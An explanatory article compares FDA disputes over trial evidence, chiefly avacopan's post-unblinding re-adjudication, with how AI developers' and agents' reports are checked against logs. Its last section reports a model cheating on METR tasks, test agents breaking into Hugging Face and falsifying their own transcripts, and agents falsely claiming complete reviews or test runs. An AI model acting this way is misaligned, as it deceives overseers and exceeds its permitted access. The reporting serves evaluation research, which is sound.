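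The two sides were using different versions of the statistical analysis plan. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Linda Marbán, Capricor's chief executive, said the FDA had relied on an unfinished version. pharmaphorum's *FDA advisors vote no to Capricor's DMD therapy* says the panel largely shared the FDA's concern that, after the trial was complete, Capricor had changed how it measured the primary outcomes. Both of the company's p-values were close to 0.05, so a modest change in method could decide whether the trial succeeded.

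A late change to the plan matters much less if the statisticians did not yet know which patients had received deramiocel. So the dates of each version of the plan and of the unblinding are more informative than either side's claim to have the right plan.

The committee voted 9 to 3 that there was no substantial evidence that deramiocel works for the heart disease Duchenne causes. According to Global Genes, Capricor objected that the vote covered a narrower use than it had proposed, and that the panel had heard more favourable comments about arm function. Marbán told BioSpace that the company was still unaware of the FDA's concerns at the end of June. The agency's decision was due by 22 August.

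### Flaws of conduct and differences in counting rules

In the RP1 dispute, both sides could be right about the numbers. FDA inspectors visited three of the trial's sites and found no substantive problems with the data, and anyone with the records of each tumour can reproduce both 47 and 22. The reader has to decide which number to use. Shrinking the injected tumours may greatly help a patient who has only a few under the skin, but the 22 responders are more relevant to a patient whose melanoma has spread to the liver and lungs.

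A different counting rule cannot fix CodeBreaK 200 in the same way, because no scans exist to show how the 20 dropouts did on docetaxel. The FDA could only calculate how unusual those patients would have to be to overturn the result. This kind of flaw is much more serious when the effect is small, and 39 uncertain patients would hardly have mattered if sotorasib had delayed progression by a year.

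A dispute about what to count can become a problem of missing data. Replimune did not record when doctors injected each tumour, so the FDA could not check whether tumours shrank before doctors injected them. Agreeing on a counting rule before a trial starts helps partly because the sponsor then knows what to record.

### What peer reviewers had not caught

In a 2025 Viewpoint article in *JAMA Oncology*, researchers at the National Cancer Center in Beijing used sotorasib to argue that regulators find problems that journals miss. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) summarises the article. The researchers compared journal articles with the FDA's presentations on three cancer treatments. For sotorasib, the journals had reported the early dropouts before the committee met, but not the early switching, the pattern in the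 doctors' readings or the re-read scans.

The other two examples are about harm to particular patients. The FDA found that olaparib, a prostate cancer drug, might lead to worse outcomes in men without a BRCA mutation, and limited the approval to men who have one. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, the agency highlighted deaths in the first months that were not clear from the published results.

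The Beijing researchers concluded that peer review is not strict enough to check complex trial data. Their three examples support only the weaker claim that it sometimes fails. The FDA tends to hold committee meetings on applications it has doubts about, so these cases can't show how often journal articles omit something important. The researchers want journals to receive the primary data and regulators to publish their own analyses in academic outlets.

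Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told Craven that publishing the analyses from committee meetings would be "a natural next step", since few people know how to find the meeting records. But he doubted that the FDA had the staff or money to do it after its recent cuts, and noted that the agency had held such meetings for only 5% to 10% of new drug approvals. He suggested reaching doctors directly with short fact boxes about each drug.

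Joseph Ross of Yale agreed that the FDA's reviews deserve more readers but was less sure about publishing them as journal articles. He said companies give the agency their data to get a drug approved and do not expect it to publish the data. He suggested that the National Library of Medicine index the reviews the FDA already posts, so that doctors searching for a drug would find the agency's assessment as well as the journal article.

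## Avacopan: results changed before the regulator saw them

In the sotorasib trial, the FDA knew both interim results and which scans had changed between them. The main trial of avacopan, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, also produced two results. The first was not statistically significant. The company then asked a doctor to reassess nine patients, and the second result was significant. The FDA received only the second result and approved the drug in October 2021. It learned about the first in 2025, from an expert report in a shareholder lawsuit.

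The FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), a letter dated 27 April, gives the agency's reasons for proposing to end avacopan's approval. The Federal Register (2026) published the same text as a public notice. Amgen bought the drug's developer, ChemoCentryx, in 2022. Amgen (2026) agrees that the main events happened but denies that anyone manipulated the data.

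### The disease and the trial

In ANCA-associated vasculitis, the immune system attacks the blood vessels and often damages the kidneys or lungs. Doctors suppress the immune system with rituximab or cyclophosphamide, plus glucocorticoids (steroids such as prednisone). Steroids can cause diabetes, fractures and many other problems, so patients would benefit from a drug that let them take less.

ChemoCentryx, a company with fewer than 200 employees, began ADVOCATE, its pivotal trial of avacopan, in March 2017. The double-blind trial randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or to gradually reduced doses of prednisone. All patients also received rituximab or cyclophosphamide.

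The trial had two primary endpoints, remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. Patients were in remission if they scored zero on a standard measure of disease activity and had taken no glucocorticoids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Sustained remission meant remission at both times with no relapse in between. A blinded adjudication committee decided which patients met these definitions.

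The steroid rule left room for judgement. Suppose a patient with a score of zero takes prednisone for a painful joint in week 50. The patient can still count as in remission if the pain comes from gout, but not if it comes from vasculitis. The FDA also found the trial's documents inconsistent, because they told doctors to avoid extra steroids as much as possible but allowed any dose for some other conditions.

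ChemoCentryx originally proposed to show only that avacopan was not much worse than prednisone at week 52. According to the Federal Register notice, the FDA told the company in 2016 that it would not consider approval unless avacopan did better.

### Fifteen days in November 2019

Medpace, the contract research organisation that ran the trial, completed its final data checks on 4 and 5 November 2019. It then locked the database, and the unblinding followed the same day. Under a plan signed the day before, a few ChemoCentryx employees could see the unblinded results to check that they were complete and consistent. They included Pirow Bekker, the chief medical officer, and Huibin Yue, the director of biostatistics. The notice describes what happened next:

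- On 8 November, Bekker received the main results. The p-value for sustained remission at week 52 was 0.1025, well above the 0.05 threshold.
- On 9 November, Bekker asked Yue to have the result verified and wrote, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here."
- On 11 November, Yue asked Medpace to check that the committee's decisions in the database matched the paper forms. Medpace reported the next day that it had found no problems, and an outside statistician confirmed the analysis.
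- On 12 November, Yue searched the unblinded data for patients with a disease score of zero who had recently taken steroids and whom the committee had classed as not in remission.
- On 13 November, Bekker sent Yue a table of nine patients whose classification might change. Yue asked the outside statistician to rerun the analysis as if the expected changes had already happened. The result was statistically significant.
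- On 14 November, Bekker spoke to the committee's chair, David Jayne, and Medpace sent him the nine patients' files.

Jayne did not know which treatment the patients had received. The files came with a version of Bekker's table that left out the reasons for changing each decision but pointed to the relevant facts, such as steroid use or an unscheduled visit. Jayne changed at least one decision for every patient.

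| Treatment | Patients judged again | Changed to remission at week 26 | Changed to sustained remission at week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avacopan | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Prednisone | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Medpace entered the changes, and the second database lock followed on 20 November. The new p-value was 0.0132. ChemoCentryx put this result in its application and left out the first one.

### How five patients changed the verdict

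The application reported sustained remission in 109 of 166 avacopan patients (65.7%) and 90 of 164 prednisone patients (54.9%). (One of the 331 patients had left the trial because a biopsy did not clearly show vasculitis.) Without the five changes, the avacopan count would have been 104, or 62.7%. The changes affected only 3% of the avacopan group, but they increased its lead from 14 patients to 19.

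The ordinary test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of 0.15 for 104 against 90 and 0.045 for 109 against 90. With four changes instead of five, the p-value would be 0.059, so by this test the company needed all five to get below 0.05. The trial's planned analysis also adjusted for differences between patients, such as whether their disease was new or had returned. It gave lower p-values for both counts, so fewer than five changes might have been enough.

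The three prednisone patients could not offset these gains, because two had left the trial too early to count as in sustained remission and the third had taken too much steroid. The company did not ask for a new decision on their week 52 results. If all three had qualified, the count would have been 109 against 93, and the ordinary test would have given a p-value of 0.095.

The search could also find only errors that had counted against avacopan. Suppose the committee had wrongly classed eight avacopan patients, four as failures and four as successes. Correcting all eight mistakes would leave the number of successes unchanged, but someone who reread only the failures would correct four and raise the number of successes by four.

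The FDA does not object to correcting errors before anyone knows the results. It thinks Bekker and Yue probably would not have looked for more patients to reassess if the first analysis had succeeded.

### Why the FDA's review missed it

FDA statisticians who ran the planned analysis on the submitted data would have got a p-value of 0.0132, the same as ChemoCentryx. The company had changed the patient outcomes before it calculated the group totals and wrote the study report, so all three agreed.

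Checking the outcomes against hospital records would not have exposed the problem either. The patients' disease scores and steroid prescriptions were the same before and after 14 November, and only the committee's decisions about the patients had changed. Inspectors who compared hospital charts with the database could therefore have found no discrepancies. An FDA doctor who judged the nine patients afresh might even have agreed with most of the new decisions, without learning how the company had picked those nine.

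In December 2020, FDA reviewers noticed that the statistical analysis plan differed from the protocol and asked whether anyone had seen the results before finishing the plan. ChemoCentryx replied that it had finalised the plan before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". The plan's final version is dated 28 October, before either lock. But the reply gave the FDA no reason to suspect that there had been an earlier lock, or that company staff had already seen the results.

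The clinical study report gave the same impression by listing 20 November as the date of the lock and stating that treatment assignments had remained blinded until after the lock. That was true of the 5 November lock but not of the 20 November one. Elsewhere, the report disclosed small corrections made to a different score after the lock and printed both the original and the revised tables. ChemoCentryx did not report the late changes that reversed the main result.

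Evidence of the changes still existed outside the application. Amgen says the trial's electronic data system and its master file, the archive of trial documents, record all of them. If the FDA had asked for every database lock form and for the outcome data as they stood at each lock, a simple comparison would have shown which patients' results had changed. But a reviewer would have needed to know, or at least suspect, that there was an earlier version.

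Even without this information, the FDA's primary review team did not recommend approval. An advisory committee of 18 outside experts was split on whether the drug was effective and safe. The director of the review division recommended approval anyway, and the head of the office above it agreed. The apparent superiority at week 52 was a key reason. The division director also thought a large international trial with quality procedures was less vulnerable to some kinds of bias. The FDA now says he would not have recommended approval if he had known about the first analysis. That is plausible given the agency's 2016 position on superiority, though it is easier to say with hindsight.

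### How the first result came out

ChemoCentryx's shareholders sued the company for securities fraud in May 2021, after the advisory committee discussed the FDA's doubts in public. Yue and Bekker gave sworn testimony in 2024. Marc Walton, an expert for the shareholders, wrote a report describing the first analysis and the unblinded selection of patients. The shareholders' lawyers filed the report with the court on 29 May 2025, more than three and a half years after the approval.

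The FDA asked for an explanation in July, and Amgen confirmed the main facts in August. The company says it learned about the changes only through the lawsuit, years after the trial. The court dismissed the shareholders' case that August but did not address the changed results in its opinion.

In January 2026, the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug voluntarily. Amgen refused and offered to have independent doctors judge the whole trial again. The FDA did not accept that this could answer its concerns. In April it proposed to withdraw the approval, arguing that there was no longer substantial evidence that the drug worked and that the application contained untrue statements of material fact.

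### Amgen's defence

Amgen argues that the committee's charter allowed the chair to judge patients again. It let the chair receive lists of changed data, with the sponsor's questions or comments, and decide whether any patient needed to be judged again. The FDA reads this as covering only patients whose hospitals had changed their data after the committee's first decision, and no hospital had done so for these nine.

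Under the same part of the charter, "no changes may be entered into EDC after data base lock". EDC is the electronic system that held the committee's decisions. What happened is hard to reconcile with this rule. The FDA also relies on a ban on sending the committee disease scores after unblinding, but concedes that the wording appears to cover only those scores.

Amgen's second argument is that the committee had made real mistakes. Six of the nine patients had taken steroids for something other than vasculitis, which the rules allowed. Three, including one of those six, had attended unscheduled visits that should have counted. The ninth patient met every condition for remission, but someone had apparently entered the wrong result. Amgen says other patients had taken steroids for permitted reasons, and the committee had correctly classed them as in remission from the start.

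It also has evidence from before the unblinding. On 24 October 2019, Medpace sent Bekker a list of patients who had taken steroids for other conditions. Bekker agreed that four of them could count as in remission, but nobody sent their cases back to the committee. All four were among the nine patients in November, so the company did not invent the case for changing those four after seeing the results.

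However, only two of those four were among the five avacopan patients whose week 52 result changed to sustained remission. Adding the patient with the data entry error makes three changes that were fairly well justified. With only those three changes, 107 avacopan patients would be in sustained remission against 90 in the comparison group, which gives a p-value of 0.08 on the ordinary test. The trial's planned analysis might still have reached statistical significance with three changes, but the p-values for the first and second locks aren't enough to tell.

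Another of the five cases is less helpful to Amgen. At a meeting on 24 October, Bekker had listed this patient among four who counted as failures because nobody could assess them at week 26. After the unblinding, Bekker and Yue put the same patient forward because the patient had made an unscheduled visit within the permitted period. The later reading of the rule may be right, but Bekker adopted it only after learning that the trial had failed and that the patient was on avacopan.

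Amgen also stresses that Jayne was blinded. Blinding protected his decision about each patient from bias towards avacopan, but it could not correct the choice of patients, which the unblinded staff had already made. That choice had the same flaw as rereading only docetaxel patients' scans in the sotorasib trial.

On the second ground for withdrawal, Amgen argues more narrowly that the law covers only literally untrue statements, not misleading ones or omissions, and that every statement the FDA cites was accurate. It also says no regulation required ChemoCentryx to describe the new decisions. But the FDA cites rules that require an application to include the results of statistical analyses and all other information pertinent to its evaluation. A failed analysis of the primary endpoint would seem pertinent on any ordinary reading. Amgen calls it "unfortunate" that the application left this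 out, and says it would not have handled the trial this way.

### Duke judges every patient again

Amgen went ahead with a new adjudication by the Duke Clinical Research Institute without the FDA's agreement. Duke had earlier re-adjudicated the rosiglitazone trial. Its doctors were blinded and judged the primary endpoints for all the patients, not just the nine. The results below come from Amgen's account of Duke's work. The p-values are two-sided and use the trial's planned method.

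| Version | Sustained remission on avacopan (of 166) | Sustained remission on prednisone (of 164) | p-value for superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 104 (62.7%) | 90 (54.9%) | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 109 (65.7%) | 90 (54.9%) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 102 (61.4%) | 86 (52.4%) | 0.056 |

Duke's count did not show that avacopan was better than prednisone at week 52. Adjusted for differences between patients, avacopan's advantage was 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval −0.3 to 19.9). Amgen says the trial missed statistical significance by one patient.

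Duke agreed with four of the five changes to sustained remission, which supports Amgen's claim that the committee had made mistakes. For the fifth patient, the hospital doctor had recorded that the prednisone was for joint and muscle pain and "not vasculitis", but Duke's doctors apparently thought the pain was a sign of active vasculitis.

Most of the changes may have been right, but the trial still missed its target because Duke also looked at the patients whom the first committee had classed as successes. Compared with the second lock, Duke counted seven fewer avacopan patients and four fewer prednisone patients in sustained remission. The five disputed changes can account for only one of the seven avacopan patients. The 2019 search could not have found the other six, because it covered only patients classed as failures.

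Duke's decisions at week 52 agreed with the earlier ones for 92.7% of patients. The two sets of doctors disagreed on about 24 patients, almost five times as many as the company needed to change the verdict. Whether the trial's result is significant at the 0.05 level therefore depends partly on who judges the patients. All three counts favour avacopan, by 8 to 11 percentage points before adjustment, so the drug may well have a benefit. But the first result and Duke's are also compatible with no benefit over prednisone.

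The FDA had already ruled out any new adjudication. According to the Federal Register notice, repeated analyses raise the risk of a false positive, different doctors may reach different decisions, and knowing the earlier results may bias them. The agency regards the analysis of 5 November 2019 as the only one that counts.

If companies could change every result as close as ADVOCATE's first one into a success, a drug no better than its comparator would falsely appear significantly better about 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Robert Gibbons, a statistician whose declaration Amgen submitted, replies that Duke tested no new hypothesis and used the same endpoints and methods as the original plan. That would be a reasonable defence of recounting every patient, but it is much weaker when the recount covers nine patients chosen after the trial had failed. Even if Gibbons is right, the FDA can still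 say that superiority is unproven, because Duke's count didn't show it either.

Duke's blinding was also at risk, because the FDA published the nine patients' identification numbers, treatments and outcomes in its April notice while Duke was still working. Amgen had asked the agency to remove these details, and says it then confirmed that Duke's doctors remained blinded.

### Is "not much worse" enough?

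Amgen now relies heavily on non-inferiority, which the trial defined as avacopan being no more than 20 percentage points worse than prednisone. Duke's count met this standard easily at both times. At week 26, 68.1% of avacopan patients and 67.1% of prednisone patients were in remission, though one passage of Amgen's submission reverses these two figures. The typical avacopan patient also took over 80% less steroid, so equal control of the disease would be valuable.

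Everyone in the trial also took rituximab or cyclophosphamide, and many avacopan patients took some steroids. If those drugs produced most of the benefit, even an ineffective capsule might have come within 20 points of prednisone. The FDA told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that a non-inferiority trial could not show that avacopan can replace glucocorticoids. Amgen responds that the approved label contains no such claim, and that the FDA's 2021 decision also relied on the non-inferiority results, the lower relapse rate and patients' need for treatment.

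Amgen also lists drugs that the FDA approved after they narrowly missed statistical significance in a trial. For example, the blood-clot drug betrixaban had a p-value of 0.054 on its primary endpoint, and one dose of viloxazine, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a p-value of 0.071 in one trial. These precedents would have been more useful to ChemoCentryx in 2020, when it could have submitted the p-value of 0.1025, explained the suspected mistakes and let the FDA judge them.

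### The request for a hearing

On 23 July 2026, Amgen asked the FDA to drop its proposal, rule in the company's favour or hold a hearing before a public advisory committee. The FDA can refuse a hearing if there is no genuine and substantial dispute about the facts. The two sides largely agree on what happened in November 2019 but disagree about whether the trial still provides reliable evidence. Amgen cites a 2025 appeals court decision, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals v. FDA*, to argue that the agency can't settle a dispute between credible experts without a hearing. Tracy Beth Høeg, who signed the April letter as acting head of the FDA's drug centre, left that post in May.

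About 3,500 Americans were taking avacopan in February 2026. Amgen warns that withdrawing the drug would send them back to treatments with more steroids and could lead to relapses. The FDA acknowledges that patients have few options, but says that if avacopan stayed on the market, a company could deceive the agency and, if caught, keep selling its drug while it tried for a better result.

The risk of liver injury makes the uncertainty about avacopan's benefit more serious. By October 2024, the FDA had identified 76 cases of liver injury with a possible or probable link to the drug, including eight deaths. Seven of the patients had biopsy-confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small bile ducts in the liver disappear. Amgen says that most reports of this syndrome came from Japan and that none had come from the United States or the European Union by January 2026. It also says that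 doctors can manage the liver risk by monitoring patients. The FDA argues that a known risk can't be justified without a proven benefit, and it has not proposed withdrawal on safety grounds alone.

### The cost of relying on one trial

ADVOCATE was the only trial the FDA used to establish that avacopan worked. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial, but only about a one in 1,600 chance of succeeding in two independent trials. A second trial also makes a failure harder to hide, because a company that could turn a near miss into a success by changing a few patients' outcomes would need the same opportunity in both trials. With aducanumab, the failure of ENGAGE gave FDA statisticians a reason to question the success of EMERGE, but reviewers of avacopan had no second large trial to compare with ADVOCATE.

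The argument for accepting one trial is strongest for rare diseases, because patients are hard to find and may not be able to wait. ADVOCATE took more than two and a half years from its start to the first database lock. In 2021, the director of the FDA's review division wrote that requiring another large trial might delay access without making avacopan's role much clearer.

The law requires confirmatory evidence alongside a single trial, and for avacopan that evidence was weak. In its 2021 review, as Amgen quotes it, the FDA found that two smaller, earlier trials were "difficult to interpret" and did not clearly support the main result, though they did not contradict it. The FDA also cited animal experiments and the lower relapse rate, but that rate came from ADVOCATE itself, so it was not an independent check.

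Amgen now also has data from ordinary medical practice, including seven studies that compared avacopan with other treatment. In a large study of insurance claims, patients on avacopan took less steroid than other patients. Their relapse rate was 19% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 41% lower to 13% higher. Doctors chose who received the drug, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

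A new randomised trial would be much better evidence than another analysis of the 2019 data. When the FDA approved avacopan, it required a further safety study, which is also measuring how well the drug works. According to the latest annual report cited in the April notice, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients.

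## AI developers' and AI agents' reports checked against the logs

Evidence of ChemoCentryx's late changes survived in the trial's electronic records, but the FDA did not know to ask for them. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, also usually leaves a log of what it read, wrote and did. No US agency examines such records before a company releases a model. A few nonprofits see some of them by agreement with the companies, and researchers have started to compare agents' reports with their logs.

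Companies report on what their models can do and how safely the models behave, while agents report on the tasks they have just finished. An agent's report is easier to check because the person who ran the agent can usually open the log. Outsiders can check a company's report only if the company gives them access.

### One model with three scores

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the AI runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). If a model completes nearly all one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour ones and few of the 20-hour ones, its time horizon is eight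 hours. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

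| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate at that length is 30% if cheating counts as failure (METR's usual rule), 60% if the five attempts are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

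METR did not consider any of the three values robust. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. The lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

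The gap comes from a rule about what counts as success, as it did with RP1's response rates of 33.6% and 15.7%. But METR also had missing data, as the FDA did with sotorasib's dropouts, because nobody knows how the model would have done on those attempts without cheating.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures for the question that mattered most for safety.

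METR had an advantage over the FDA in that it could run its own experiment on the model instead of reanalysing the company's. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

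### Six days with OpenAI's records

Another METR project was closer to the FDA's reading of patient data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

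OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI also set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. A text search for the place where the agents had left most of their messages had selected about 1,200 of the transcripts.

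The agreement with OpenAI limited the work to seven questions. According to a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days at its offices. They spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had put the data together and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

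To check whether records were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An FDA inspector could similarly pick heart attacks from hospital charts and look for them in the sponsor's database. This method would miss any agent that never posted a message.

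Other gaps were harder to close:

- OpenAI assured the researchers that it had not removed anything from the transcripts. They saw no sign that it had, but they had to take this largely on trust.
- More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents themselves had created. Those the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out successful tampering elsewhere. A log is much better evidence than an agent's summary only if the agent can't alter it.
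- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets.
- The researchers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, according to a passage of the report quoted in readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

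OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also acknowledge that some of their decisions while drafting and editing the report were affected by knowing that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. FDA reviewers don't have this concern because they don't need a company's invitation to review its data.

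METR had asked for broader access before the investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How well agents' reports match their logs

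Researchers can study agents' reports on a much larger scale, because they can run the agents and keep every log. The clearest measurements come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 AI models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would find them.

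A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Another AI model then compared each agent's report with the list of files that agent had covered.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
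| It missed files, and its report admitted this | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| It missed files, and its report did not mention this | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| It missed files, but its report claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

More than half of the reports were misleading about how much the agent had read. Among reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The way reports were misleading also differed by model. Grok-4.6 rarely reported a complete review, but two thirds of its reports on incomplete reviews did not mention the unread material.

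Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. The agents that covered every file still missed about a third of the defects, so a log showing that an agent opened a file doesn't show that the agent understood what was wrong with it.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This generally increased the number of complete reviews, but the gap still went undisclosed in 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model.

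These percentages apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus models. They suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task, but they did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to correct false claims by rewarding an older model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

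Evidence from ordinary use is less alarming, but not reassuring. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the agent's plan, log and final report, where available, for each of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, while the report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11.

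A summary has to leave out most of the details, so a low figure is not a fault in itself. More seriously, some reports included results that the work done did not establish. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run the tests.

On average, agents left about 28% of their planned steps undone. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. If its report lists all three steps, someone who approved the plan will think the agent carried it out. The measure behind this finding is coarse because it reduces everything to six broad types of action.

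Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found a problem with using AI to check these reports. They hand-checked 99 claims that an AI model had already compared with the logs. The AI model had accepted 66 of them as supported, but the human check accepted only 36. The two disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those cases the AI model had accepted a claim that the human check did not. They therefore used the AI model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported only to conclude that the true share is probably higher.

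Tang and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Because this is a share of the problem episodes rather than of all sessions, it can't be compared directly with the figures from the file reviews.

### When the log is honest but the conclusion is weak

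AI agents can also run experiments and write scientific papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the inspected cases. It adds that most of this evidence comes from expert reviews or a single AI judge, and reports no known study that compares these verdicts, claim by claim, with the judgments of human readers who did not know the verdicts.

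*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in a more recent experiment. The experiment used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for use of the model, plus separate computing power for experiments. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work on the conference's six-point scale.

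The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. But they had abandoned promising ideas after small tests and then drawn broad negative conclusions. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

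When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code, they found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. The agents had also dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. A reviewer who only compared the papers with the logs might therefore have approved both papers. Nguyen objected that the experiments could not support the conclusion, and recognizing that required knowing the subject well.

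AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance and warned that six failed measures did not prove a general negative. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. In their final reports, they also cited a favourable review that the most lenient outside review tool had given an early draft.

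The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem to depend on one model.

### Does the written reasoning explain the decision?

Many logs include an agent's reasoning, which can make a decision easier to follow. But the model writes this text too, and Smyth and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers.

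Suppose an agent recommends supplier A and writes that A is the cheapest. A reviewer can confirm from the log that the agent opened the price list and that A's price was the lowest, but not whether the agent would have picked A anyway because it was at the top of the list. A researcher could test this by changing the order and running the agent many times. If the recommendation often changed with the order, price was not the whole reason. This test requires access to the model as well as the log, so Wijk and colleagues could not have done it with the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

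### Who decides what outsiders can see?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump presented a voluntary accord that month encouraging AI companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Critics compared leaving the rules to the companies to letting drug makers sell products without regulatory clearance.

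Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

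Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does.

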